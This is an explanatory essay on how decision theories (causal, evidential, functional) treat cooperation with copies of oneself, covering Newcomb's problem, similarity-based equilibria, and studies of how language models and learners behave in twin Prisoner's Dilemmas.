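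Because the models were instructed to maximise points, the study is a fair test of whether selfish agents will cooperate but a poor guide to how the same models behave when a user gives them an ordinary task. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats per match-up are too few to trust any single pairing, and they base their conclusions on the totals. In the Public Goods game with contracts, for instance, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, but its results varied too much between runs for the average to be reliable.

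All six models in *CoopEval* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The weakest models caused most of the failures with contracts and mediators, which gives some reason to expect that stronger models will use them better. The results give no reason to expect stronger models to cooperate more without contracts or mediators. Reputation is the hardest case to predict, since capable models also did badly with it.

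The experiments also assumed reliable enforcement. The researchers' software collected every payment, carried out every mediator's plan and kept every record accurately. Agents from different companies would need someone they all trust to do this.

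## Should an agent cooperate with a copy of itself?

Contracts, mediators and repeated play all depend on something beyond the single game, such as an enforcer, a go-between or future rounds. Two copies of the same program might be able to cooperate without any of these. Suppose two customers buy the same negotiating agent, and the two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same information and no way to communicate. Each knows that the other runs the same code. If the program is deterministic, both copies will make the same choice, so they will get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. Should knowing this change what they do?

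Conitzer and Oesterheld note that few humans face such an extreme case. Near-copies, such as two agents trained with the same learning algorithm on similar data, raise the same question. Philosophers have argued about it for more than fifty years, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes of money.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A being has already predicted your choice, and as far as you know it has never been wrong about you. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

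| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, where 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*.

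The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other prisoner declines the $1,000. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction, and it can come before or after yours as long as you cannot affect it. Lewis adds that the best way to predict someone is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch, so a copy is about as good a predictor as there could be.

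The running game has the same structure with smaller stakes. Defecting gives a player 1 point, and cooperating gives the other player 3. Adding these points produces the payoffs for all four outcomes in the table.

### The case for defecting

Causal decision theorists reason that nothing the agent chooses now can affect what the copy does. Let *q* be the probability that the copy cooperates. The agent expects 3*q* points from cooperating and 3*q* + 1 from defecting. Finding out that the other player is a copy may change *q*, but defecting remains better by 1 point.

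Causal decision theorists rely on this kind of dominance argument only when the act has no influence on the facts in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying helps determine whether she passes. An isolated copy meets the condition because the agent's act has no influence on what the copy does.

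The argument for defecting becomes more persuasive if someone else already knows what the copy will do. A column in Scientific American (1974) asked what one should choose in Newcomb's problem if other people can see into the opaque box from behind. A friend standing there would want you to take both boxes, whether the friend saw a million dollars or an empty box. In the same way, anyone who knew what the copy was going to do, and cared only about your agent's payoff, would advise your agent to defect, and an agent that cooperates knows it is going against that advice.

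The usual objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box end up richer. Wolfgang Schwarz, a causal decision theorist, accepts this in *On Functional Decision Theory* but denies that it makes their choice rational. He argues that the predictor had already put a million dollars in their box, so they could have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

Causal decision theorists can also agree that it is better to *become* someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, provided there is still time to influence the prediction. Similarly, a developer who writes the code for both copies causes both of their choices, so even a developer who accepts causal decision theory has reason to write an agent that cooperates with its copies. The dispute is about what an agent should do once it is running and can no longer affect its copy.

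### The case for cooperating

Evidential decision theorists ask which choice it would be better to learn that one had made. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 when the other player matches and 0 otherwise, so it expects 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 when the other matches and 4 otherwise, so it expects *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. Cooperating is at least as good if

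3*p* ≥ 4 − 3*p*, that is, if *p* ≥ 2/3.

With an exact copy, *p* is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. Under CDT the agent should defect at every *p*, including 1.

Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. In the running game *r* is 1/3, which gives 2/3 again. In Newcomb's problem *r* is 1/1,000, so the predictor only needs to be right slightly more than 50.05% of the time. The disagreement therefore arises even when predictors and copies are far from perfect. Lewis himself thought that one should defect however alike the two prisoners are.

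Evidential decision theorists hold that the dominance argument works only if the facts are *probabilistically* independent of the act, as many of *Scientific American*'s readers wrote in to say. On this view, the student goes wrong because studying makes passing more likely, and an agent that defects against its copy makes the same mistake, since its defecting makes the copy's defection more likely. Both sides can explain why the student should study, but they disagree about whether the explanation has to mention causes. The student's case can't settle this, because studying both helps cause passing and is evidence of it.

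The case for evidential decision theory is strongest when the players are exact copies. Defecting is attractive because the agent might get 4 while the other player gets 0, but two copies of a deterministic program with the same input cannot produce that outcome. To be tempted by it, the agent has to imagine changing its own output while the copy's stays the same. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) states the assumption that allows this, that a free decision is counterfactually independent of anything not in its future. Leslie (1991) rejects the assumption for perfect doubles. If a double in another half of the universe is certain to throw a stone whenever I do, I can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done.

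Causal decision theorists answer that certainty changes nothing, because an agent that cooperated would still have done better by defecting. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that someone who already expects to take both boxes can appeal only to the aim of getting more than they would have got by taking one, and that this aim cannot justify the choice. The disagreement is fundamental, since each side judges the act by a comparison that the other thinks irrelevant. For exact copies, the evidential comparison seems more natural because it covers only outcomes that can occur. When the similarity is looser, getting 4 becomes possible again, and more depends on whether mere correlation is a reason to act.

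### Superrationality and functional decision theory

Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion about copies in the 1980s by a different route, which he called superrationality. If a symmetric game has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so each should choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. In the running game, two players who both cooperate with probability *x* each expect a payoff of 1 + 2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 1.

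A superrational player doesn't need to estimate *p*, but it does need a symmetric game and partners who reason as it does. An evidential decision theorist can use any correlation between the players' choices. Lewis points out that two prisoners may also be alike because they share the same sorts of irrationality. That likeness would be enough for evidential decision theory, but not for superrationality, which relies on each player finding the one rational answer.

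In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third view, functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function had a different output everywhere it is computed. A copy computes the same function, so the agent should cooperate. A predictor who models the agent accurately also computes it, so the agent should take one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows how FDT differs from CDT by drawing the decision and the mechanism behind it as separate nodes in a graph. A CDT agent imagines changing the decision, while an FDT agent imagines changing the mechanism.

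FDT and EDT differ when a correlation has some other source. The standard example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking does no harm but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. EDT's critics say it implies that people shouldn't smoke, since smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Its defenders reply that people who already know how much they like cigarettes learn nothing more about the lesion by lighting one. Under FDT, smoking is fine because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision.

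*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case in which the difference costs money. An AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the agent's source code then sends it a message asking for a large payment, though less than $150 million. The researcher explains in the message that he sends it only in two cases: no scandal is coming and the agent will pay, or a scandal is coming and the agent will refuse. Paying would therefore prove that no scandal is coming, so under EDT the agent pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that pays gets the message in the 99.6% of cases where no scandal is coming, while one that refuses gets it only when a scandal is already coming, so under FDT the agent refuses.

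FDT seems to give the more attractive answer in each of these cases, but it relies on the notion of two programs computing the same function. Although this notion is clear for identical code, nobody has made it precise for real systems that run different programs. Suppose language models from two companies make the same choice 80% of the time. Under EDT each should cooperate, because 80% is above 2/3. Under FDT it depends on whether they agree because they reason in the same way or because of something else, such as a shared bias towards the first option on a list.

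### Taking money from causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that the predictor never gave them a chance at the million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for a case without this excuse, in which the agent could walk away without losing anything but chooses to lose money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or none. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%. Any box the buyer takes contains the money only if she was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. Buying a box therefore loses the buyer 25 cents on average, and the buyer would do better to buy neither.

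A buyer who follows CDT reasons differently, because the boxes are already full or empty. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of a half or more. The buyer expects that box to be worth at least $1.50 and pays $1 for it. After the purchase, even this buyer agrees that the box is probably empty.

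The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose the sale is on Tuesday, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it. The buyer therefore pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

A causal decision theorist would have to be very hard to predict to avoid this loss, because the seller needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of them at $1.05 or more but gets 94.5 cents on average. The buyer could defeat her by tossing a coin, but orthodox CDT never requires a coin toss, and a seller who can see the buyer toss one can threaten to empty both boxes. Software can be easier to predict than people, since anyone with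 the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

Another reply is that sensible people often look inconsistent over a sequence of decisions. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to be bound to take one box, and afterwards would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, because the prediction comes between the two choices and ends the agent's influence over the box. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent also loses money on average in the single sale, which involves no sequence of decisions.

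The remaining response is to repair the theory. One proposal is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan they would have chosen on Monday, which avoids the certain loss but not the expected one. Another is for the buyer to accept only a choice that still looks best once they know they will make it, but if they can't randomise, by tossing a coin for example, then neither taking a box nor leaving passes this test. A more promising repair is for the buyer to consider several probabilities for what is in the boxes and judge each option by the least favourable one, which leads them to decline both boxes.

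In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying in the first place. He argues that an agent should use the beliefs it has at the moment of choice. Leaning towards either box makes that box look empty and the other look better, so the rational state is indecision. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. If the seller can, no choice is stable. Even then, Schwarz thinks that leaving is intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality has no answer. A programmer still has to make the agent do something, and a seller who has read the code can foresee what the agent will do.

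Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and it is very strong against the orthodox version, but it doesn't show that copies should cooperate. The cautious buyer who declines both boxes would still defect against a copy, since defecting earns 1 point more under every probability. EDT can also be exploited, as the scandal message shows and betting arguments about forgetful agents suggest.

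### Policies that respond to similarity

The dispute matters less if the agents' owners can choose how their agents treat similar opponents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each owner submits a policy. Before acting, each agent sees a number that measures how different the two policies are, and cooperates if that number is at or below a threshold its owner chose.

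In the main example, each agent's number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the distance is 0.25. The first agent cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates half the time.

Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when both owners choose a threshold of 1. The distance is then 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate, and each owner gets 3 points with the running game's payoffs. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9. The distance rises to 0.1, and this owner's agent now defects 20% of the time, which raises the owner's payoff by 0.2. But the other agent also observes the distance and defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first owner's payoff by 0.3. The first owner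 ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3.

No one has to accept EDT for this to work. An owner's choice of policy *causes* the other agent to see a larger or smaller difference, so an owner who follows CDT will also choose a threshold of 1 if the other owner does.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem: for any individually rational outcome, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. This includes lopsided outcomes, in which one player always cooperates and the other often defects, but these require contrived measures. The best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric, its payoffs add up as they do in the running game, the measure treats the players alike and rates copies as most similar, and one further technical condition holds. Otherwise, an owner who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

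Even the simple example still has bad equilibria. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both agents always defect, and if both are 0.4, each cooperates 40% of the time. The scheme also depends on a measure that registers every move towards defection. An owner who found a way to defect while still appearing similar would get 4.

### Agents that take similarity into account themselves

Often nobody has set a threshold in advance, so the agent has to decide for itself how to treat a partner that is 80% similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) offers an equilibrium concept for such agents, developed to describe how language models reason when told how similar they are to a partner. All players start with the same strategy *s*. An agent considering a different strategy assumes that each other player will switch with it with probability *b* and otherwise stay with *s*.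 If no switch looks profitable under this assumption, *s* is a *b-similarity equilibrium*.

In the running game, mutual defection gives each agent 1. An agent that switches to cooperating gets 3 if the other switches too, which happens with probability *b*, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 3*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 1/3. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3. An agent that switches to defecting expects *b* + 4(1 − *b*) = 4 − 3*b*, which is more than 3 only if *b* is below 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium if *b* is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one if *b* is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, any shared strategy is an equilibrium.

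This threshold is equivalent to the 2/3 found earlier, but on a different scale. The probability *p* includes lucky matches, and a partner that tosses a fair coin matches half the time. The choice in the running game depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent does, because cooperating loses the agent 1 point and the other's cooperation gains it 3. The probability that the other player cooperates is *p* if the agent cooperates and 1 − *p* if it defects, a difference of 2*p* − 1. In Kundu and colleagues' model this difference is *b*, so *p* = 2/3 corresponds to *b* = 1/3.

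| Matching probability *p* | Similarity *b* | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When *b* = 0, no one else switches strategy when one agent does, so the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria in which all players use the same strategy. When *b* = 1, everyone switches together, so the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

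Between these extremes, Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose. Let *R* be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With two players, any equilibrium gives each of them at least what the best shared strategy would give, minus *R*(1 − *b*). This is because an agent can always consider switching to the best shared strategy. With probability *b* the other player switches too and the agent gets the full benefit, and otherwise it falls short by at most *R*. At *b* = 0.9 this guarantees each player 2.6 in the running example, although they get 3.

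With *n* players, the possible loss grows to *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹), because all the other players have to join in. With ten players and *b* = 0.9, the loss can reach about 61% of *R*, so even high similarity guarantees little in a large group.

For some values of *b* there may be no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player scores 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1. An agent that switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other also switches, so on average it does better than before. If both players randomise, they often fail to match, and an agent gains by switching to some single action because a similar partner may make the same switch and tie with it. Every shared strategy is unstable for one of these reasons whenever *b* is strictly between 0 and 1, although equilibria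 exist when *b* is exactly 0 or 1.

The Traveler's Dilemma has such a gap too. In the version with quality levels from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4, two agents at 0 each get 2. An agent that switches to 7 expects 9*b*, so staying at 0 is stable only if *b* is at most 2/9. At any higher level, an agent gains by undercutting by one step unless *b* is at least 1/2. Nothing is stable between 2/9 and 1/2. Above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both agents to provide the highest quality, as humanity wanted.

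Kundu and colleagues do not claim that an ideally rational agent would reason this way. A causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as only a correlation will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma no matter how high *b* is.

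## What do trained AI systems do when they face copies of themselves?

Developers rarely write a decision theory into an AI system. They train the system on text and rewards. How it treats copies of itself results from that training, and some common training methods favour defection.

### What learning rules favour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A *value-based* learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

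Suppose such a learner plays the running Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy that always has the same estimates, and both currently cooperate with probability *x*. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating at every *x*, and the learner's estimates reflect this, so it defects more often. The copy changes in the same way, and *x* falls until each player gets 1 point per round. Both would earn more by always cooperating, but the learner doesn't move toward that policy because it estimates only the values of single actions, not of whole policies.

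In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments in which the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action. They proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy in such an environment, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available given that the learner follows that policy. When the opponent in a symmetric game follows the learner's policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is therefore to defect.

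In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box but not what it will do this time. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. The learner therefore ends up taking both and getting 5, although it would have earned 10 by always taking one.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the city he predicts. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between cities.

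Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car by having it drive carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving may well get better results. But once people know that a whole fleet drives carefully, they may cut in front of its cars more often. The test correctly measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it doesn't measure how other drivers respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

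The result depends on what the other party responds to. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy and the learner cannot randomise unpredictably. With an accurate predictor, the learner finds the large prize when it takes one box, so it learns to take one box. Learners that estimate the value of whole policies also end up choosing what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

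### Learners that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for learners with limited computing power. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can work out every mathematical fact, which leads to contradictions when the value of an option depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options could infer its own choice, and would then prefer the other option.

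Their learner faces a long sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner keeps testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

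In the example, one hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises a reward of 0.5. The reward always matches the promise, so the learner can't reject the hypothesis forever. The learner's estimate must then rise to at least 0.5, and its actual rewards must match that estimate. Since the other option pays 0 whenever the learner takes it, the learner must take the certain option almost every time.

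The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees each actual choice. A hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts a reward of $1,000,000 proves accurate, so the learner comes to take one box. It doesn't consider what the other option would have paid, which is the comparison that leads causal decision theorists to take both. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their learners generally choose as EDT recommends in simple cases of this kind, though not by calculating expected utility as EDT prescribes.

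An auction meets both conditions. The hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but never stops, so even a discredited one eventually gets tested again.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for two such learners playing each other. The learners can settle arbitrarily close to any combination of payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. This includes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each learner considers only the current round. Cooperation can last if, for example, both learners test defection in the same rounds. Defecting then earns only 1 point, so a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts 4 points loses credit.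 If the learners tested defection at different times, defecting would earn the predicted 4 points and cooperation would break down. The theorem shows that learners can meet this standard and cooperate, but not that they are likely to.

### Training a language model against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a direct test of whether any of this carries over to language models. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against other instances of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

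In one prompt, the model ran one of two stalls at a one-day fair and had to either hold its price or slash it. The other vendor was an instance of the same model, reading the same sheet and facing the same choice. Before training, Kimi considered the dominance argument for slashing, then the argument that identical reasoners will choose alike, and after long deliberation held its price.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

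Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores

(7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15.

Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it scores

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15.

The group average is 1/2. Training therefore weakens the reasoning that led to cooperation and strengthens the reasoning that led to defection.

The same happens with any other mixture. If *k* of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperator scores (2*k* − 17)/15 and a defector scores 2*k*/15, so a defector always scores 17/15 more. The group average is *k*/16, so it falls as defection spreads. If all 16 cooperate, they all score the same and training changes nothing. But a single defector among 15 cooperators would score 2 when the group average is 15/16, so training would reinforce even a rare defection.

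The outcome depends on how the researchers paired the answers. All 16 answers come from the same model and prompt, so each has the same probability of cooperating, but two answers can still differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If the researchers had scored each answer against an exact duplicate of itself, answers that cooperated would have scored 1 and answers that defected 0, and the same algorithm would have trained the model to cooperate. The two versions of Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since the predictor responds to the learner's probabilities in one and to its actual choice in the other.

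Training Kimi for 70 steps on 32 prompts, which were stories about stalls and similar dilemmas, changed what it said about abstract philosophy. Across 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had favoured only EDT.

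Kimi did not apply the new attitude consistently, however. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. Its reasoning seemed to arrive at the forum's view that cooperation is rational. Mentioning people who hold that view was apparently enough to bring back the old answer.

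The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible, using a very simple environment and design choices that let them observe it with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train their products directly on dilemmas between twins. Other training with many agents might produce a similar pressure, perhaps a much weaker and noisier one, but there might also be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a real product, and they note that developers may be able to override it easily with further training.

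### What models say about decision theory

The 130 attitude questions come from DTBench, a benchmark from a team at Redwood Research. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. The other 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on these. A second expert checked every answer, so the makers believe a perfect reasoner would score at or near 100%.

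The two kinds of question measure different things, since a model can know exactly what CDT recommends in a case without agreeing with it. But the results seem to be related. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model, reports that greater capability correlates with attitudes more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues, who quote this finding, credit Oesterheld and others with first establishing the trend.

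A correlation across models doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, because more capable models also differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them. The Kimi experiment is another reason for caution, since it changed a model's attitudes without giving it any new argument. If developers train future models more heavily against one another, the trend could weaken or reverse.

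A model that seems to prefer EDT on the benchmark may prefer another theory, such as functional decision theory (FDT). FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and exact copies, so many questions can't separate the two. Before training, when Kimi favored a theory other than CDT, it was mostly FDT or a related theory popular on LessWrong. When the researchers asked two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory they preferred, each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

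### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested what models do when told that another player resembles them. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the running game. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other agent had received the same information. They made up these percentages and collected ten answers for each setting.

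Without mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but less as similarity rose further, and never at 100%. In one answer at 100%, it reasoned that both players would recognise defection as the dominant action and therefore defect. It used the similarity to predict its partner's choice from its own, but only after deciding to defect.

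There are good signs that the six models were reasoning about the game. In the *b*-similarity model, where a partner joins the agent's change of strategy with probability *b*, cooperating is the better choice in this game when *b* is above 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 points without increasing what an agent gives up by cooperating, the threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached almost full cooperation at values between 10% and 30%. When Gemini had more time to reason, its switch to cooperation became sharper and moved close to the predicted 50%.

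The models' written reasoning is also consistent with this. They treated maximising their own points as an important consideration at every level of similarity, and rarely showed concern for the players' combined payoff. As the similarity score rose, they argued more often that similar players will reach the same decision, doing so in up to 96% of answers.

In a separate study, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and reached the same conclusion. The models treated a partner differently when they inferred that its choices correlated with their own, and whether the partner was the same model made no further difference. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

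### Sound reasoning or response to a label?

Other results are harder to reconcile with sound reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. Gemma stopped cooperating when the prompt described the players as 20% different instead of 80% similar, and started again only when the difference was 0%. Claude always defected under this wording.

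Adding a third player also reduced cooperation more than the payoffs can explain. In the Public Goods game, DeepSeek never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Gemma cooperated only at 100% similarity. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets half a point back directly. Each of the two partners adds another half point with probability *b*, so the total expected return is 0.5 + *b*. The player therefore gains by contributing whenever *b* is above 50%, exactly as in Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. They point out that at 50% similarity, both partners follow a player's lead only 25% of the time, but this doesn't change the threshold, because each partner's contribution is worth half a point to the player whatever the other partner does.

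The clearest warning comes from a test that varied what the score was said to measure. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that it measured agreement on a particular set of questions, such as moral dilemmas or a personality test. In two cases, the score instead compared die rolls or coin tosses randomly assigned to the agents by an outside process. Such a score can't help predict how any agent will decide, but Gemini and Claude responded to it much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and when the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

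Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with measured ones. One method computed the score directly, usually as the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. In another, each model judged its partner's similarity from the partner's answers, its written reasoning, or both. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. The table shows how much of the possible gain over mutual defection they achieved, calculated from their average payoffs.

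| Questions used | Measured agreement | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers only | Judged from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

At best, these scores did about as well as contracts, the most successful arrangement in *CoopEval*. But agreement on a personality test produced far more cooperation than agreement on Newcomb-like problems, which were much more relevant to the decision the models faced. The models cooperated when the score was high, largely regardless of what it measured. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, they often gave different answers, yet judged themselves to be similar after reading each other's work.

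The payoffs also help check how well similarity predicted behaviour. In this game, the share of the gain that a group achieves equals the share of its choices that are cooperative. GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every similarity level in the first experiment. If it always defected here too and the other four players always cooperated, the group would achieve exactly 80% of the gain, the highest figure in the table. GPT would get 3 points against each partner, and the partner would get none. In that case, a high similarity score would have made those partners easier to exploit.

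The models that cooperate seem to reason fairly well from a similarity score once they accept it, but they are poor at judging whether to accept it. Accepting it was reasonable in the first experiment, because they were told outright in the prompt that the other agent reasoned similarly about strategic problems. In a real market, agents would receive such claims from parties who want them to cooperate, so Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. To save money, they also tested mostly cheaper models at a low reasoning setting, so stronger models may be more sceptical.

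### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might work out for itself how similar its partner is, instead of relying on someone else's score. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents that do this. Their *embedded* agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, whereas standard reinforcement learning theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it predicts. The embedded agent holds beliefs about whole universes that each include its own behaviour, so an action it is considering can be evidence about which universe it lives in.

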